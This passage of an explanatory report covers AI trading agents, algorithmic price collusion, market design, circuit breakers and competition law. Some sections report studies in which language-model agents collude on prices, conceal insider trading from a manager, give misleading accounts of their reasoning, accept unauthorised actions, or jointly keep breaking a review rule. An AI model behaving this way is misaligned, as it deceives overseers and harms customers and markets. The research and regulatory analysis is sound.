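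| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

A third seller reduced the profits of all the models that had been above the Nash level, as it did with Q-learning. Most of the small models earned less than the Nash profit. Llama's score with two sellers is so low that it must have sold below cost on average. A test with small models could therefore make a market look safely competitive only because the models trade badly.

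Newer models don't consistently charge more. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their first prompt with GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79. Their profit figures imply an index value of about 0.43, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4 under the second prompt, which had encouraged undercutting. They didn't test GPT-5.2 with the second prompt, so the results don't show whether newer models are less sensitive to wording. In Lee and Park's three-seller games, switching between two similar prompts made no significant difference to GPT-5 or the Claude models, but with only three runs per prompt, the test could have detected only a very large effect.

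The newest models in these market results are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. Better models will probably stop missing obvious trades, because the mistake costs their owners money. They are less likely to give up high prices, which are profitable.

Owners can also reintroduce trial and error by tuning their agents' prompts. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which automatically optimised prompts led to stable prices near the monopoly level, through a strategy that carried over to new markets. A firm that keeps whichever prompt earns the most is running a learning algorithm, even if the model never changes. The Q-learning results may be a better guide to that process than to a single model used without this tuning.

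### Messages, oversight and pressure

Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested agents closer to those on an exchange. Over 30 rounds, five sellers with costs of $80 traded with five buyers who valued the good at $100. The sellers used GPT-4.1 in the main tests. In some sessions, they could message each other. In others, an overseer read the messages and limited them to five characters if it found clear collusion, or the sellers received a threat from the chief executive to decommission those with poor margins.

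Every trade creates $20 of gains, and at most 150 trades are possible. Dividing the sellers' total profit by their average profit per trade gives a rough count of completed trades.

| Sellers' conditions | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
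| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers who could send messages wrote more about coordinating and asked for higher prices, but they seem to have sold much less. Their profits were lower on average, whereas a successful cartel's would have been higher, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The researchers treat $90 as the competitive price, but it is only the midpoint of the range that balances supply and demand, $80 to $100. A price of $96 is within that range, so it doesn't by itself show collusion. According to the chief executive's message, management also scored sellers on their average sale price, which gave each seller a reason to hold out for a higher price even if the others didn't.

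Under an overseer, sellers limited to five characters sent symbols such as a downward arrow, but their prices became lower and less uniform. When the sellers were also under pressure to make money, oversight made almost no difference to prices. An exchange that warns agents about collusion should expect that instructions from the agents' owners can weaken the warning's effect.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

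A supervisor can read a language model's reasoning, which is impossible with a Q-learning table, but the text may not give the real reason for a trade. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues review, researchers gave GPT-4 inside information while it was trading under pressure. GPT-4 traded on the information more often than not, and usually concealed the reason from its manager. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no, although GPT-4 agents had already kept prices high in their experiments.

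A model that explains its prices accurately doesn't necessarily price competitively. Lee and Park compared the causes that each model gave for its prices with the statistical patterns in those prices. GPT-5's explanations matched best, scoring 0.94 out of 1 with two sellers, but GPT-5 still charged more than the Nash price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote openly about cooperating but described what it was reacting to much less accurately. In one game with three sellers, the Claude agents discussed all six possible influences of one firm on another, while the prices showed only one.

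A search for cooperative language would therefore have flagged Claude, but a search for misleading explanations would not have flagged GPT-5. Lee and Park's measures of intention and cooperation are both crude, since they classified intentions partly by looking for certain words and counted any price clearly above the rival's last one as cooperative.

Written plans slightly affect prices. Fish and colleagues rewound their games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 0.04 on average, compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Changing the notes and watching the price is a better test of whether plans affect behaviour than reading the notes. The small effect suggests that much of the behaviour has other causes.

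Written rules have similar limits. In another test that Ren and colleagues describe, a financial agent accepted all 36 attempts to make it take unauthorised actions. It still accepted 20 with rules in its prompt, but none succeeded when a separate program checked each proposed action.

### Changing the partner or the reward

Q-learners' collusion usually breaks down when they meet a new rival. Collusion between language models seems to depend less on a particular partner, but it still requires one that responds. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient language-model sellers settled into high prices after about 195 rounds on average. When a Q-learner replaced one of them, the remaining language model kept trying to establish high prices, but the Q-learner didn't respond and lasting collusion never formed. A market with several kinds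 of agent may therefore be less prone to collusion.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied what keeps cooperation going once it has formed, using a code-checking task rather than a trading one. Two agents reviewed each other's work and were allowed to approve it only after seeing a complete log, but the log was always too long for the messages they could send. Approving correct work anyway earned 10 points. For each model, Cahyono saved 15 pairs after both agents had broken the rule together twice, then continued each pair under different conditions.

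| After the change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both told that rewards had stopped: rounds in which both broke the rule | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| One agent replaced, no reward: approvals by the agent that stayed | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| One agent replaced, no reward: approvals by the newcomer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories erased, no reward: rounds in which both broke the rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |

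If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to break the rule too. With GPT-6-Luna, rule-breaking returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs when one experienced agent remained, but in 2 of 15 when both agents were new.

The agents' persistence is less surprising than it sounds, because they gave up very little by carrying on. Even a 10-point penalty for approving without the log only cancelled the 10 points for approving correct work. By contrast, a trader that kept prices high after its rival started undercutting would lose customers. Cahyono also tried a pricing game and a double auction with GPT-6-Luna, but new agents didn't start out competing, so there was no way to tell a surviving agreement from ordinary behaviour.

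The experiment still suggests that suspending one of two misbehaving agents may not be enough, because the other may keep the habit in its memory. Cahyono got better results by fixing the cause. When the agents could send complete logs, they almost always read them and rejected faulty work, even with their memories intact.

### When many traders share a model

Language models also create a risk unrelated to collusion. A market price can be accurate even if every trader judges value poorly, because some guess too high and others too low. If many traders use the same model, they may all be wrong in the same direction, which could make the price inaccurate.

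Suppose *n* traders each misjudge a share's value by a typical amount σ, and the correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ. The typical error in their average estimate is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If each trader is typically wrong by 10 cents, the average is wrong by:

| Correlation between errors | 100 traders | 10,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 cent | 0.1 cents |
| 0.2 | 4.6 cents | 4.5 cents |
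| 0.5 | 7.1 cents | 7.1 cents |

If traders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 100 traders are together only about as accurate as two independent ones, and adding thousands more barely helps. Averaging across traders that use the same model cancels out random variation in its answers but leaves any bias built into the model.

Ren and colleagues review several studies that suggest language-model traders could make the same errors. In one study, agents with similar prompts behaved alike in a simulated market. In another, most models preferred technology stocks and large companies. In a third, models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one, so one false rating could lead to the same error in thousands of accounts at once.

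In experiments at the Federal Reserve, language models herded less than people and relied more on their own information. This eases the worry that trading agents will copy each other, which could be especially harmful in a crisis. But agents can still share errors, because two copies of a model can misread the same announcement without influencing each other.

Traders with better information can profit by correcting a shared error, so the damage depends on how much money follows the model and how much is available to trade against it. The $250 million in Robinhood's agent accounts is too little to move the price of a large stock for long. Changing how the exchange matches orders wouldn't remove the error, because a batch auction would combine the same mistaken orders into one price. None of the studies Ren and colleagues review measures how closely live agents' positions move together, but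 a broker that keeps agents in separate accounts already has the data to measure this.

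## What do live markets show about algorithmic coordination?

Most of the evidence that agents can learn to keep profits high comes from simulations, where researchers know how every agent learns and what the competitive price would be. In live markets, they usually know neither. The best field evidence on pricing software comes from petrol stations and online shops, and the best real-world test of whether an exchange rule can curb coordination involved human dealers in the 1990s.

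### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change immediately to a public database, so they can see rivals' prices as easily as drivers can. Pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available to stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the database to study how margins changed, where a margin is the gap between a station's price and its wholesale cost after tax.

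No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. They tracked habits such as how often a station changed prices or how fast it reacted to a rival, and found the week in which each habit changed most sharply. If two or more of a station's habits changed within four weeks of each other, they counted it as an adopter. Most of the changes came in mid-2017, which fits the software's arrival.

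Stations that adopted the software tended to be in busier areas with more competition, and a simple statistical comparison showed almost no effect on margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted, because a head office that supports the software makes adoption more likely whatever the local conditions.

An earlier version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), gives the most detail on postal areas with exactly two stations.

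| Which stations had adopted | Change in average margin, cents per litre |
|---|---|
| One of the two | No clear change |
| Both | +3.2 (38%) |
| Both, first six months | +0.6 (could be chance) |
| Both, seven to twelve months | +1.2 (weak evidence) |
| Both, after a year | +3.9 |

Stations with no rival in their area saw no clear change in their average margin. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises the final version of the study, in which adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations where all had adopted.

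Better forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also have helped stations without rivals. The software also does not seem to have merely failed to learn to compete, because margins would then have started high and perhaps fallen. Where both stations had adopted the software, the chance that one matched the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but they became no quicker to follow price rises.

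The evidence is weaker on how large the effect was and what caused it. Only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station areas had two adopters, and the margin of error around the 3.2-cent rise runs from roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents. The 2021 version also estimates that adoption by both stations cut the chance of the more expensive station undercutting the cheaper one by 13 percentage points. That chance was only about 10% before adoption, so a drop that large is impossible, though the direction may be right. If a brand changed its pricing policy in some other way when it introduced the software, the effect of that change would be attributed to the software.

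The year-long delay also supports the simulations less than it first appears to. Stations whose price-setting frequency shifted then changed prices about nine times a day, or some 3,300 times a year, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents typically needed 850,000 rounds to converge. The stations' software must have learned from past data, used a much faster method, or followed hand-written rules. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. Some of the pairs may therefore have shared a supplier, which is a different problem from two agents learning separately.

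### When one seller reprices faster

Pricing software can raise prices without collusion if it lets one seller react faster than another. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large US online retailers over about 18 months. Two of the retailers could change prices within the hour, one daily, and two weekly, early on Sunday mornings. When a weekly retailer changed a price, the two fastest became more likely to change theirs over the next two or three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

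An example shows why a slow seller might charge more. Two shops share 16 customers a day, and each gets eight if their prices are equal. For every dollar one shop undercuts the other, it gains two of the other's customers. The table shows each shop's markup over cost and its daily profit.

| | Slow shop's markup | Fast shop's markup | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
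| Both set prices at the same moment | $4.00 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $32.00 |
| Slow shop prices first, fast shop responds | $6.00 | $5.00 | $36.00 | $50.00 |
| Slow shop cuts its price | $4.50 | $5.00 | $40.50 | $35.00 |
| Fast shop responds to the cut | $4.50 | $4.25 | $33.75 | $36.13 |

The slow shop would like to cut its markup to $4.50, but the fast shop would respond almost at once with a markup of $4.25, leaving the slow shop with less than the $36 it started with. The slow shop therefore keeps its price high. The fast shop would choose $4.25 because that is its most profitable response to $4.50, not to punish the slow shop. Both shops end up charging more than they would if they set prices at the same time.

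Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to the five retailers and estimated that differences in speed and automation raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. Those figures come from comparing the real market with a simulated one, and slower retailers may also charge more because their customers care less about price. The mechanism is sound, and it widens the problem for supervisors because a test for punishment would not detect it.

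*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a firm that changes prices faster than its rival and commits to a pricing rule for several periods. This firm can raise prices by itself, even if its rival considers only current profit, and customers can end up worse off than under a full cartel. In simulations, a rival that learned by trial and error soon learned to charge the high prices.

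Differences in pricing speed don't seem to explain the German results, because a station without a pricing algorithm saw no change in its margin when its rival adopted one. But Brown and MacKay show that if both firms use rules that react to each other's prices, high prices can last without any scheme to punish cheating. Two stations that automatically match each other's price cuts might be keeping prices high in this way.

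This is another argument for batch auctions with hidden quotes, because a fast market maker couldn't respond to a slow one's quote before the next order arrived. In the example, both shops would return to $4, though on an exchange the fast market maker could still respond in the next auction.

### The missing odd eighths

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) exposed the clearest case of coordination on a real stock market, among Nasdaq's human dealers. Prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar (12.5 cents), and the dealers avoided the odd eighths, which kept spreads on most heavily traded stocks at 25 cents or more.

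The SEC later identified the convention that a dealer whose own buying and selling prices were 75 cents or more apart was expected to quote only in quarter-dollar steps. More than 80% of domestic stocks on Nasdaq's main list followed this pattern. The average stock had 11 market makers and some had more than 50, so having many competitors was evidently not enough to prevent coordination.

Nasdaq's trading practices made that coordination easier. Dealers usually filled their own customers' orders at the best price on the screen, even when another dealer was quoting it. A dealer that bought 1,000 shares from one customer and sold them to another earned $250 with a 25-cent spread. If it narrowed the spread to 12.5 cents, it earned $125 and attracted few new customers, because other dealers matched its price without quoting it. So undercutting often reduced a dealer's profit even before other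 dealers retaliated by making angry phone calls or refusing to trade.

The same dealers behaved differently on Instinet, a private and anonymous trading system, where they used odd and even eighths almost equally in the same stocks. Anonymity was part of the reason, but the SEC thought it mattered more that Instinet prices didn't change the prices dealers had to give the public.

Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* that after newspapers reported an earlier study of the practice, average spreads in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft fell by nearly 50% in a day, and Apple's fell the next trading day. No exchange rule had changed, which strongly suggests that the dealers' costs hadn't required such wide spreads. Publicity worked because people feared for their reputations and expected lawsuits, so it wouldn't change a Q-learning agent's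 behavior unless the agent's owner intervened.

### Letting customers compete with dealers

The lasting fix was the SEC's order-handling rules, which from January 20, 1997 required dealers to display customers' orders that improved on their own quotes. If dealers were buying at $20.00 and selling at $20.25, and a customer offered to buy at $20.125, everyone would see a spread of 12.5 cents. Better prices that dealers had posted on private systems also had to appear on Nasdaq, which closed the Instinet loophole.

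The SEC phased in the rules one group of stocks at a time, which makes the effect of the rules easier to separate from general market trends. *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths* (Barclay, Christie and colleagues, 1999) found that spreads fell by about 30%, with no sign that the market had worsened in other ways.

The Nasdaq case is the best real-world evidence that a trading rule can undo the effects of coordination, but it doesn't separate those effects from other causes of wide spreads. Customers' orders would have narrowed spreads even if dealers had been competing honestly. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, showed that Nasdaq's fixed price step could have kept spreads above cost despite competition, as in Cartea and colleagues' model. Legal pressure on the dealers since 1994 may also have narrowed spreads. But the rule didn't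 depend on proving collusion, because it let people with no stake in the dealers' convention offer better prices.

Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found evidence that, after the reform, dealers still avoided odd price steps when their names were attached to their quotes, but used them more when they could quote anonymously. This adds to the case for publishing prices without traders' names.

An exchange that already shows everyone's orders has no reform like Nasdaq's left to make, because investors there can already post a better price if learning market makers keep spreads wide. Markets where customers must trade with a dealer, including many bond and currency markets, have more to gain from such a reform.

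### Learning alone and sharing an adviser

Two landlords could each run a program that tracks advertised rents and learns what to charge. The programs would have to learn on their own that it is more profitable not to undercut each other. Alternatively, both landlords could send their private lease records to one company, which recommends rents to each of them. The company can see both landlords' actual rents and vacancies, and may recommend high rents to both because that makes its service worth more. Lawyers call this hub-and-spoke collusion when the rivals coordinate through the company.

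US officials worried about shared pricing algorithms well before the current generation of AI. According to Ecer and Ekmekci's *Between Efficiency and Illegality*, the Justice Department objected to a proposed settlement over Google Books in 2010 partly because rivals would have delegated pricing to a common algorithm.

The largest test has been RealPage, whose software recommends rents for apartment buildings. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023. The Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that RealPage used competing landlords' private data to help them keep rents up. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to settle without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars the software from using rivals' private data when it recommends a rent, and lets it train on such data only if the data is at least a year old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features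 that limited rent cuts, and accept a monitor. More than two dozen landlords separately agreed to pay renters over $141 million.

The government's case against RealPage ended in a settlement, without a ruling on whether the software broke the law. The remedy allows the software to use year-old records, which can help it estimate demand but don't show whether a rival cut its rent last week. The settlement doesn't restrict software that learns from public prices, as most simulated agents do.

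Two trading firms can license the same language model without revealing anything to each other, so sharing a model differs from sharing a service like RealPage. The arrangement would closely resemble RealPage if a vendor used both firms' private orders to advise each of them.

### What competition law covers

High prices alone don't violate Section 1 of the US Sherman Act or Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, because both require some form of coordination between firms. Section 1 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without making a formal agreement.

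| What rivals do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Each runs its own learning agent, without contact | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| They agree to keep prices high and use software to do it | Illegal | Illegal |
| They give private data to a service that advises all of them | Can be illegal | Can be illegal |
| They license the same software, which pools no private data | Generally lawful by itself | Generally lawful unless they use it to coordinate |

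An American appeals court supported the last row in August 2025, when it rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The customers suing hadn't shown that the software shared the hotels' confidential information. But a California law in force from January 2026 specifically covers shared pricing algorithms used as part of a conspiracy, and makes it easier for such cases to survive an early request for dismissal.

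Under EU law, very little contact can be enough to establish collusion. The operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system messaged travel agencies that it was capping their online discounts at 3%. The EU's top court ruled in 2016 that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines add that a firm can't escape liability by blaming its algorithm.

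In the Nasdaq case, investigators found no evidence that the dealers had ever met to fix spreads, but the Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) still alleged a price-fixing agreement, based on the convention and the pressure to follow it. The settlement required 24 firms to record and review samples of their traders' phone calls. Under its terms, similar behaviour alone wouldn't count as a violation.

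This leaves independent learning largely outside competition law, even if the agents punish each other as a human cartel would. Germany's Monopoly Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm grew, firms accused of an infringement might have to prove that their algorithms hadn't contributed to it. Lawyers are still looking for alternatives, and *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) proposes a new framework for algorithmic pricing.

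### Has anyone caught learning agents on an exchange?

No published study appears to have shown tacit collusion by learning agents on a live financial exchange. The closest case is Arbitrum's auction for faster trading, where two firms largely stopped bidding against each other, but nobody has shown that learning agents made that decision. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that such collusion doesn't happen, since outsiders can rarely see which firm sent an order, let alone how its software set the price.

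A convincing study would need records of every order with the sender's identity, like the London data on speed races but covering months or years. Researchers would also need to know when each firm started using a learning agent, what data the agent trained on and whether any supplier served several firms. European rules already require firms to use a code to identify the algorithm behind a trade, but the code doesn't show whether the algorithm learns.

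Researchers could then repeat the German comparison using shares in which none, one or all of the main market makers had switched to learning agents. They would have to estimate each firm's losses to better-informed traders and its cost of holding shares, because a rise in either can widen spreads without collusion.

Even a clear rise in spreads would not be enough to identify the cause, as was true with petrol. To test whether market makers punish a rival for quoting more tightly, an exchange could give one of them, chosen at random, a temporary rebate in certain shares, so that it narrows its quotes without its rivals knowing why. If the rivals were competing, they would probably narrow their own quotes a little. If they instead narrowed them so far that the favoured firm lost money by quoting tightly, and widened them again once it stopped, that would be much stronger evidence of a cartel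 than anything yet published about a live exchange.

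## Who can change the rules, and what are regulators preparing?

An exchange that suspected collusion could run that experiment with rebates, and one that worried about sniping could switch to batch auctions. But an exchange has little reason to do either unless it expects to profit or a regulator insists.

### What exchanges earn from the speed race

US stock exchanges earn very little from trading itself. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, put the average fee at $0.0001 per share on each side, or a cent for 100 shares. Exchanges earn much more from selling speed. In 2015, the three main exchange groups took in between $675 million and $791 million from fast data feeds and colocation, which lets a trading firm keep its computers next to the exchange's. If that revenue then grew by 10% a year, slower than before, it reached at least $1.3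 billion in 2022.

Two US rules keep trading fees low. One lets any exchange trade a stock, wherever it is listed, and the other bars an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than the best quote displayed elsewhere. Brokers therefore search every exchange, and an exchange that raises its fee loses trades. But each exchange is the only seller of speed on its own market, because a fast connection to Nasdaq is useless for sniping on the New York Stock Exchange.

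In the model, exchanges first choose continuous trading or batch auctions, then set their fees. Trading firms then decide where to buy speed, and trading begins. The trading stage adds privately informed traders to the earlier sniping model. Suppose each piece of news moves the share's value by 3 cents, and for every four investors who arrive there is one piece of public news and one piece of private news. Under continuous trading, a market maker loses money on both kinds of news, so the half-spread *h* solves 4*h* = 2(3 − *h*), which gives 1 cent. A batch auction removes the loss from public news, so the equation becomes 4*h* = 3 − *h* and the half-spread falls to 0.6 cents.

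A single batch exchange would therefore win all the trading, even if its fee used up much of the difference. Suppose sniping is worth $100 million a year, and there are three exchanges and six fast firms. The exchanges can't take all of it, because fast firms could move their quotes to a cheaper exchange and investors would follow. With *M* exchanges and *N* fast firms, the exchanges' total share is less than *M*/((*M* − 1)(*N* − 1)), which is 30% here.

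| Exchanges' choices | Profit of an exchange that batches | Profit of an exchange that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All three stay continuous | – | Up to $10 million each, if they share equally |
| One switches to batch auctions | More than $83 million | Nothing |
| Two or three switch | Nothing | Nothing |

The problem is in the last row, where a second exchange copies the first. The two then compete their trading fees down to zero, and neither can sell speed. An exchange that moves first gains only until its rivals copy it, and then permanently loses its income from selling speed.

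This is the same trade-off that sustains a cartel. In the example, an exchange earns more by keeping continuous trading if the period before rivals can copy the new design accounts for less than about 12% (10/83) of the value of a permanent income. At an interest rate of 5%, that means rivals can copy it within about two and a half years. An exchange that earned only $1 million from speed would gain by switching even if rivals could copy it after three months. The trade-off doesn't depend on any agreement between the exchanges, and Budish and colleagues don't accuse them of one.

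### When a new exchange could succeed

In the model, a new exchange can attract trading because a market maker can post a better quote there and brokers will find it immediately. In Wah and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, nobody wanted to be first into an empty batch market. A new exchange also has no speed revenue to lose, and the same would be true of a venue built for language-model agents that take seconds to decide.

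An exchange with a new design does have to pay to get started. IEX raised more than $100 million before the SEC approved it as an exchange in 2016. A new design may also fail to win approval, so a $50 million application with an even chance of success in effect costs $100 million for each approval. Budish and colleagues suggest that regulators could cut these costs, say in advance which designs they would welcome, or temporarily stop rivals from copying a new design. They roughly calculate that one to two years of protection might be enough. Regulators could also require batch auctions, but in the model they don't have to.

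The record fits the part of the argument about incentives. The small Chicago Stock Exchange made the most complete attempt by a US exchange to end sniping when it proposed a delay in 2017 that would protect market makers. Larger exchanges objected. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the plan in 2018. Regulators have been an obstacle too. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar delay at another exchange, Cboe EDGA.

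There is much less support for the prediction that a batch exchange would win all the trading. IEX has stayed small, though its original delay protected only some orders, so it isn't a clean test. Europe's periodic auctions have also stayed small, which may be because Europe has no equivalent of the US rule protecting the best quote and most of those auctions take their prices from other markets. The model also assumes a batch interval so short, probably under a millisecond, that two events never fall in the same batch. It therefore doesn't establish that investors would move to auctions held every tenth of a second, the interval Budish had earlier suggested.

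Investors could in principle pay for a better exchange themselves. Sniping costs them $5 billion a year in stock markets, which has a present value of $100 billion at a 5% interest rate. But few funds would build an exchange to save half a basis point per trade, while fast firms and exchanges have a great deal to lose from the change.

### When agents react alike

Central banks are more worried that many agents could respond to the same signal in the same way. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warns in the speech *Agents of change* that this could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress.

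Even slight similarity between agents' decisions matters. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell ten shares of a $10 stock, and every 100 shares of net buying or selling moves the price by half a cent, as in the earlier Kyle example. If each agent is as likely to buy as to sell, the typical net order is 10 × √(1,000 + 1,000 × 999 × ρ) shares, where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions.

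| Correlation between agents | Typical net order | Typical price move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 shares | 1.6 cents |
| 0.1 | 3,176 shares | 16 cents |
| 0.5 | 7,075 shares | 35 cents |
| 1 | 10,000 shares | 50 cents |

At a correlation of 0.1, most pairs of agents would look almost unrelated, but the price would move ten times as far as if the agents were independent. The calculation leaves out traders who would buy after an unjustified fall. These traders would limit the damage in calm markets, so the danger is greatest when they are missing.

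The Dow Jones index of large US companies was already down about 2.5% on May 6, 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, when a program began selling $4 billion of index futures. According to a September 2010 joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, high-frequency firms first bought the futures, then started selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. Share indexes, by then down more than 4% on the day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes.

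The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many market makers had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden price move, because it might mean their data was wrong. That was sensible for each firm, but so many paused at once that only token quotes were left to fill some orders, as low as a cent or as high as $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their level minutes earlier.

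These programs followed fixed rules and came from different firms, so a crash of this kind can happen without learning or a shared model. The crash also suggests that a regulator looking for dangerous similarity among agents should check when they stop quoting as well as what they buy and sell.

### Pauses that traders can see coming

A five-second trading pause stopped the fall in futures. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system triggered the pause automatically when it detected that further sales would push the price too far. Buyers returned, and prices began to recover.

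US regulators built on this after the crash. When a stock leaves a price band, often 5% either side of its recent average, and stays outside it for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a 20% fall closes it until the next day. Trading in a halted stock normally restarts with a single-price auction, so continuous exchanges already use batching when they are under the most strain.

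A pause gives people and slow agents time to work out what has happened. Five seconds was enough for the trading programs of 2010, but a language-model agent might need longer to read the news and check its positions. Even a long pause won't help much if every agent runs the same model and reaches the same conclusion again, because a pause works by letting in different traders, such as a pension fund that thinks the shares are now cheap.

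Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it. Suppose ten agents hold shares in a market that is down 6%, with a halt due at 7%. Selling now costs each agent 0.3% in price impact. If the halt comes first, the agent expects to get 2% less when trading resumes, so it should sell now if the chance of a halt is above 15%. Suppose that chance is 10% if the other nine wait and 28% if they all sell. Each agent then does best by doing what the others do, so everyone waiting and everyone selling are both Nash equilibria. Copies of one model could all switch from waiting to selling at the same time.

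In a model published in 2024, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing similarly found that a market-wide halt lowered prices and raised volatility before it was triggered, and made the market more likely to reach the threshold as it got close. China seemed to experience this in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a market closure after a 7% fall. On January 7, the market hit the 7% limit within a couple of minutes of reopening from the first halt, and regulators abandoned the system the next day.

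The US halts worked better than China's. The market reached the 7% limit on four days in March 2020, and a review by exchanges and other firms concluded that the pauses had calmed trading without doing harm. The reviewers were partly judging their own system. Still, a wide gap between the first limit and the next, which China lacked, probably gives traders less reason to rush to sell before the next halt.

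Learning agents add some uncertainty because market-wide halts are so rare. A Q-learning agent trained on ordinary days would have no halts in its training data, so it couldn't have learned to sell early or respond sensibly in any other way. A language model's training data does include descriptions of halts. A firm can add halts to its training simulator, but this might teach its agent to sell early.

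### Kill switches and order limits

A kill switch cancels all of a trader's orders and blocks new ones. It suits a single faulty program, such as Knight Capital's in 2012. It is less useful when hundreds of agents are each selling a modest amount as their owners intended, because none is obviously faulty. Switching off market makers' agents would also remove the quotes that a falling market needs most, and stopping an agent halfway through a hedge could leave its owner with a large unprotected position.

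Breeden raises the possibility of a market-wide version that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. In practice, this would be a circuit breaker for everyone unless exchanges could tell which orders came from AI. Even then, human traders who knew that AI trading was about to stop would have a reason to sell beforehand.

Limits on orders act earlier and can reject an order that is too large, too far from the market price or one of too many in a second. Their value depends on whether someone can override them. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the rest to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and European share prices briefly fell.

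An agent that learns can get around a limit without breaking it. If the exchange rejects any order above 10,000 shares, an agent that loses money from rejections will learn to split an order for 12,000 into two orders of 6,000. A cap on the agent's total position or trading speed is harder to get around, but the owner could still split the trading among several agents. Limits therefore need to apply to the firm or customer behind the agents.

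### What the Bank of England is testing

The Bank's concern has grown over the past two years. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, warned in May 2024 that trading agents could make shocks worse or collude in ways that were hard to detect. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Hall also expected heads of trading to answer for any failure. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

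By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These dangers would call for different remedies. Simulations support the warning about collusion mainly when there are few agents and little noise, and nobody has found such collusion on a live exchange. The threat to liquidity has a precedent in 2010.

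The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, cites recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups. It also warns that shared technology and suppliers are tying financial firms more closely together. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee doesn't think agents play a large part in the most important financial functions yet, but it wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority.

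In an October survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, about 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial firms in general, so the figures for trading could be quite different. Breeden said in June that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

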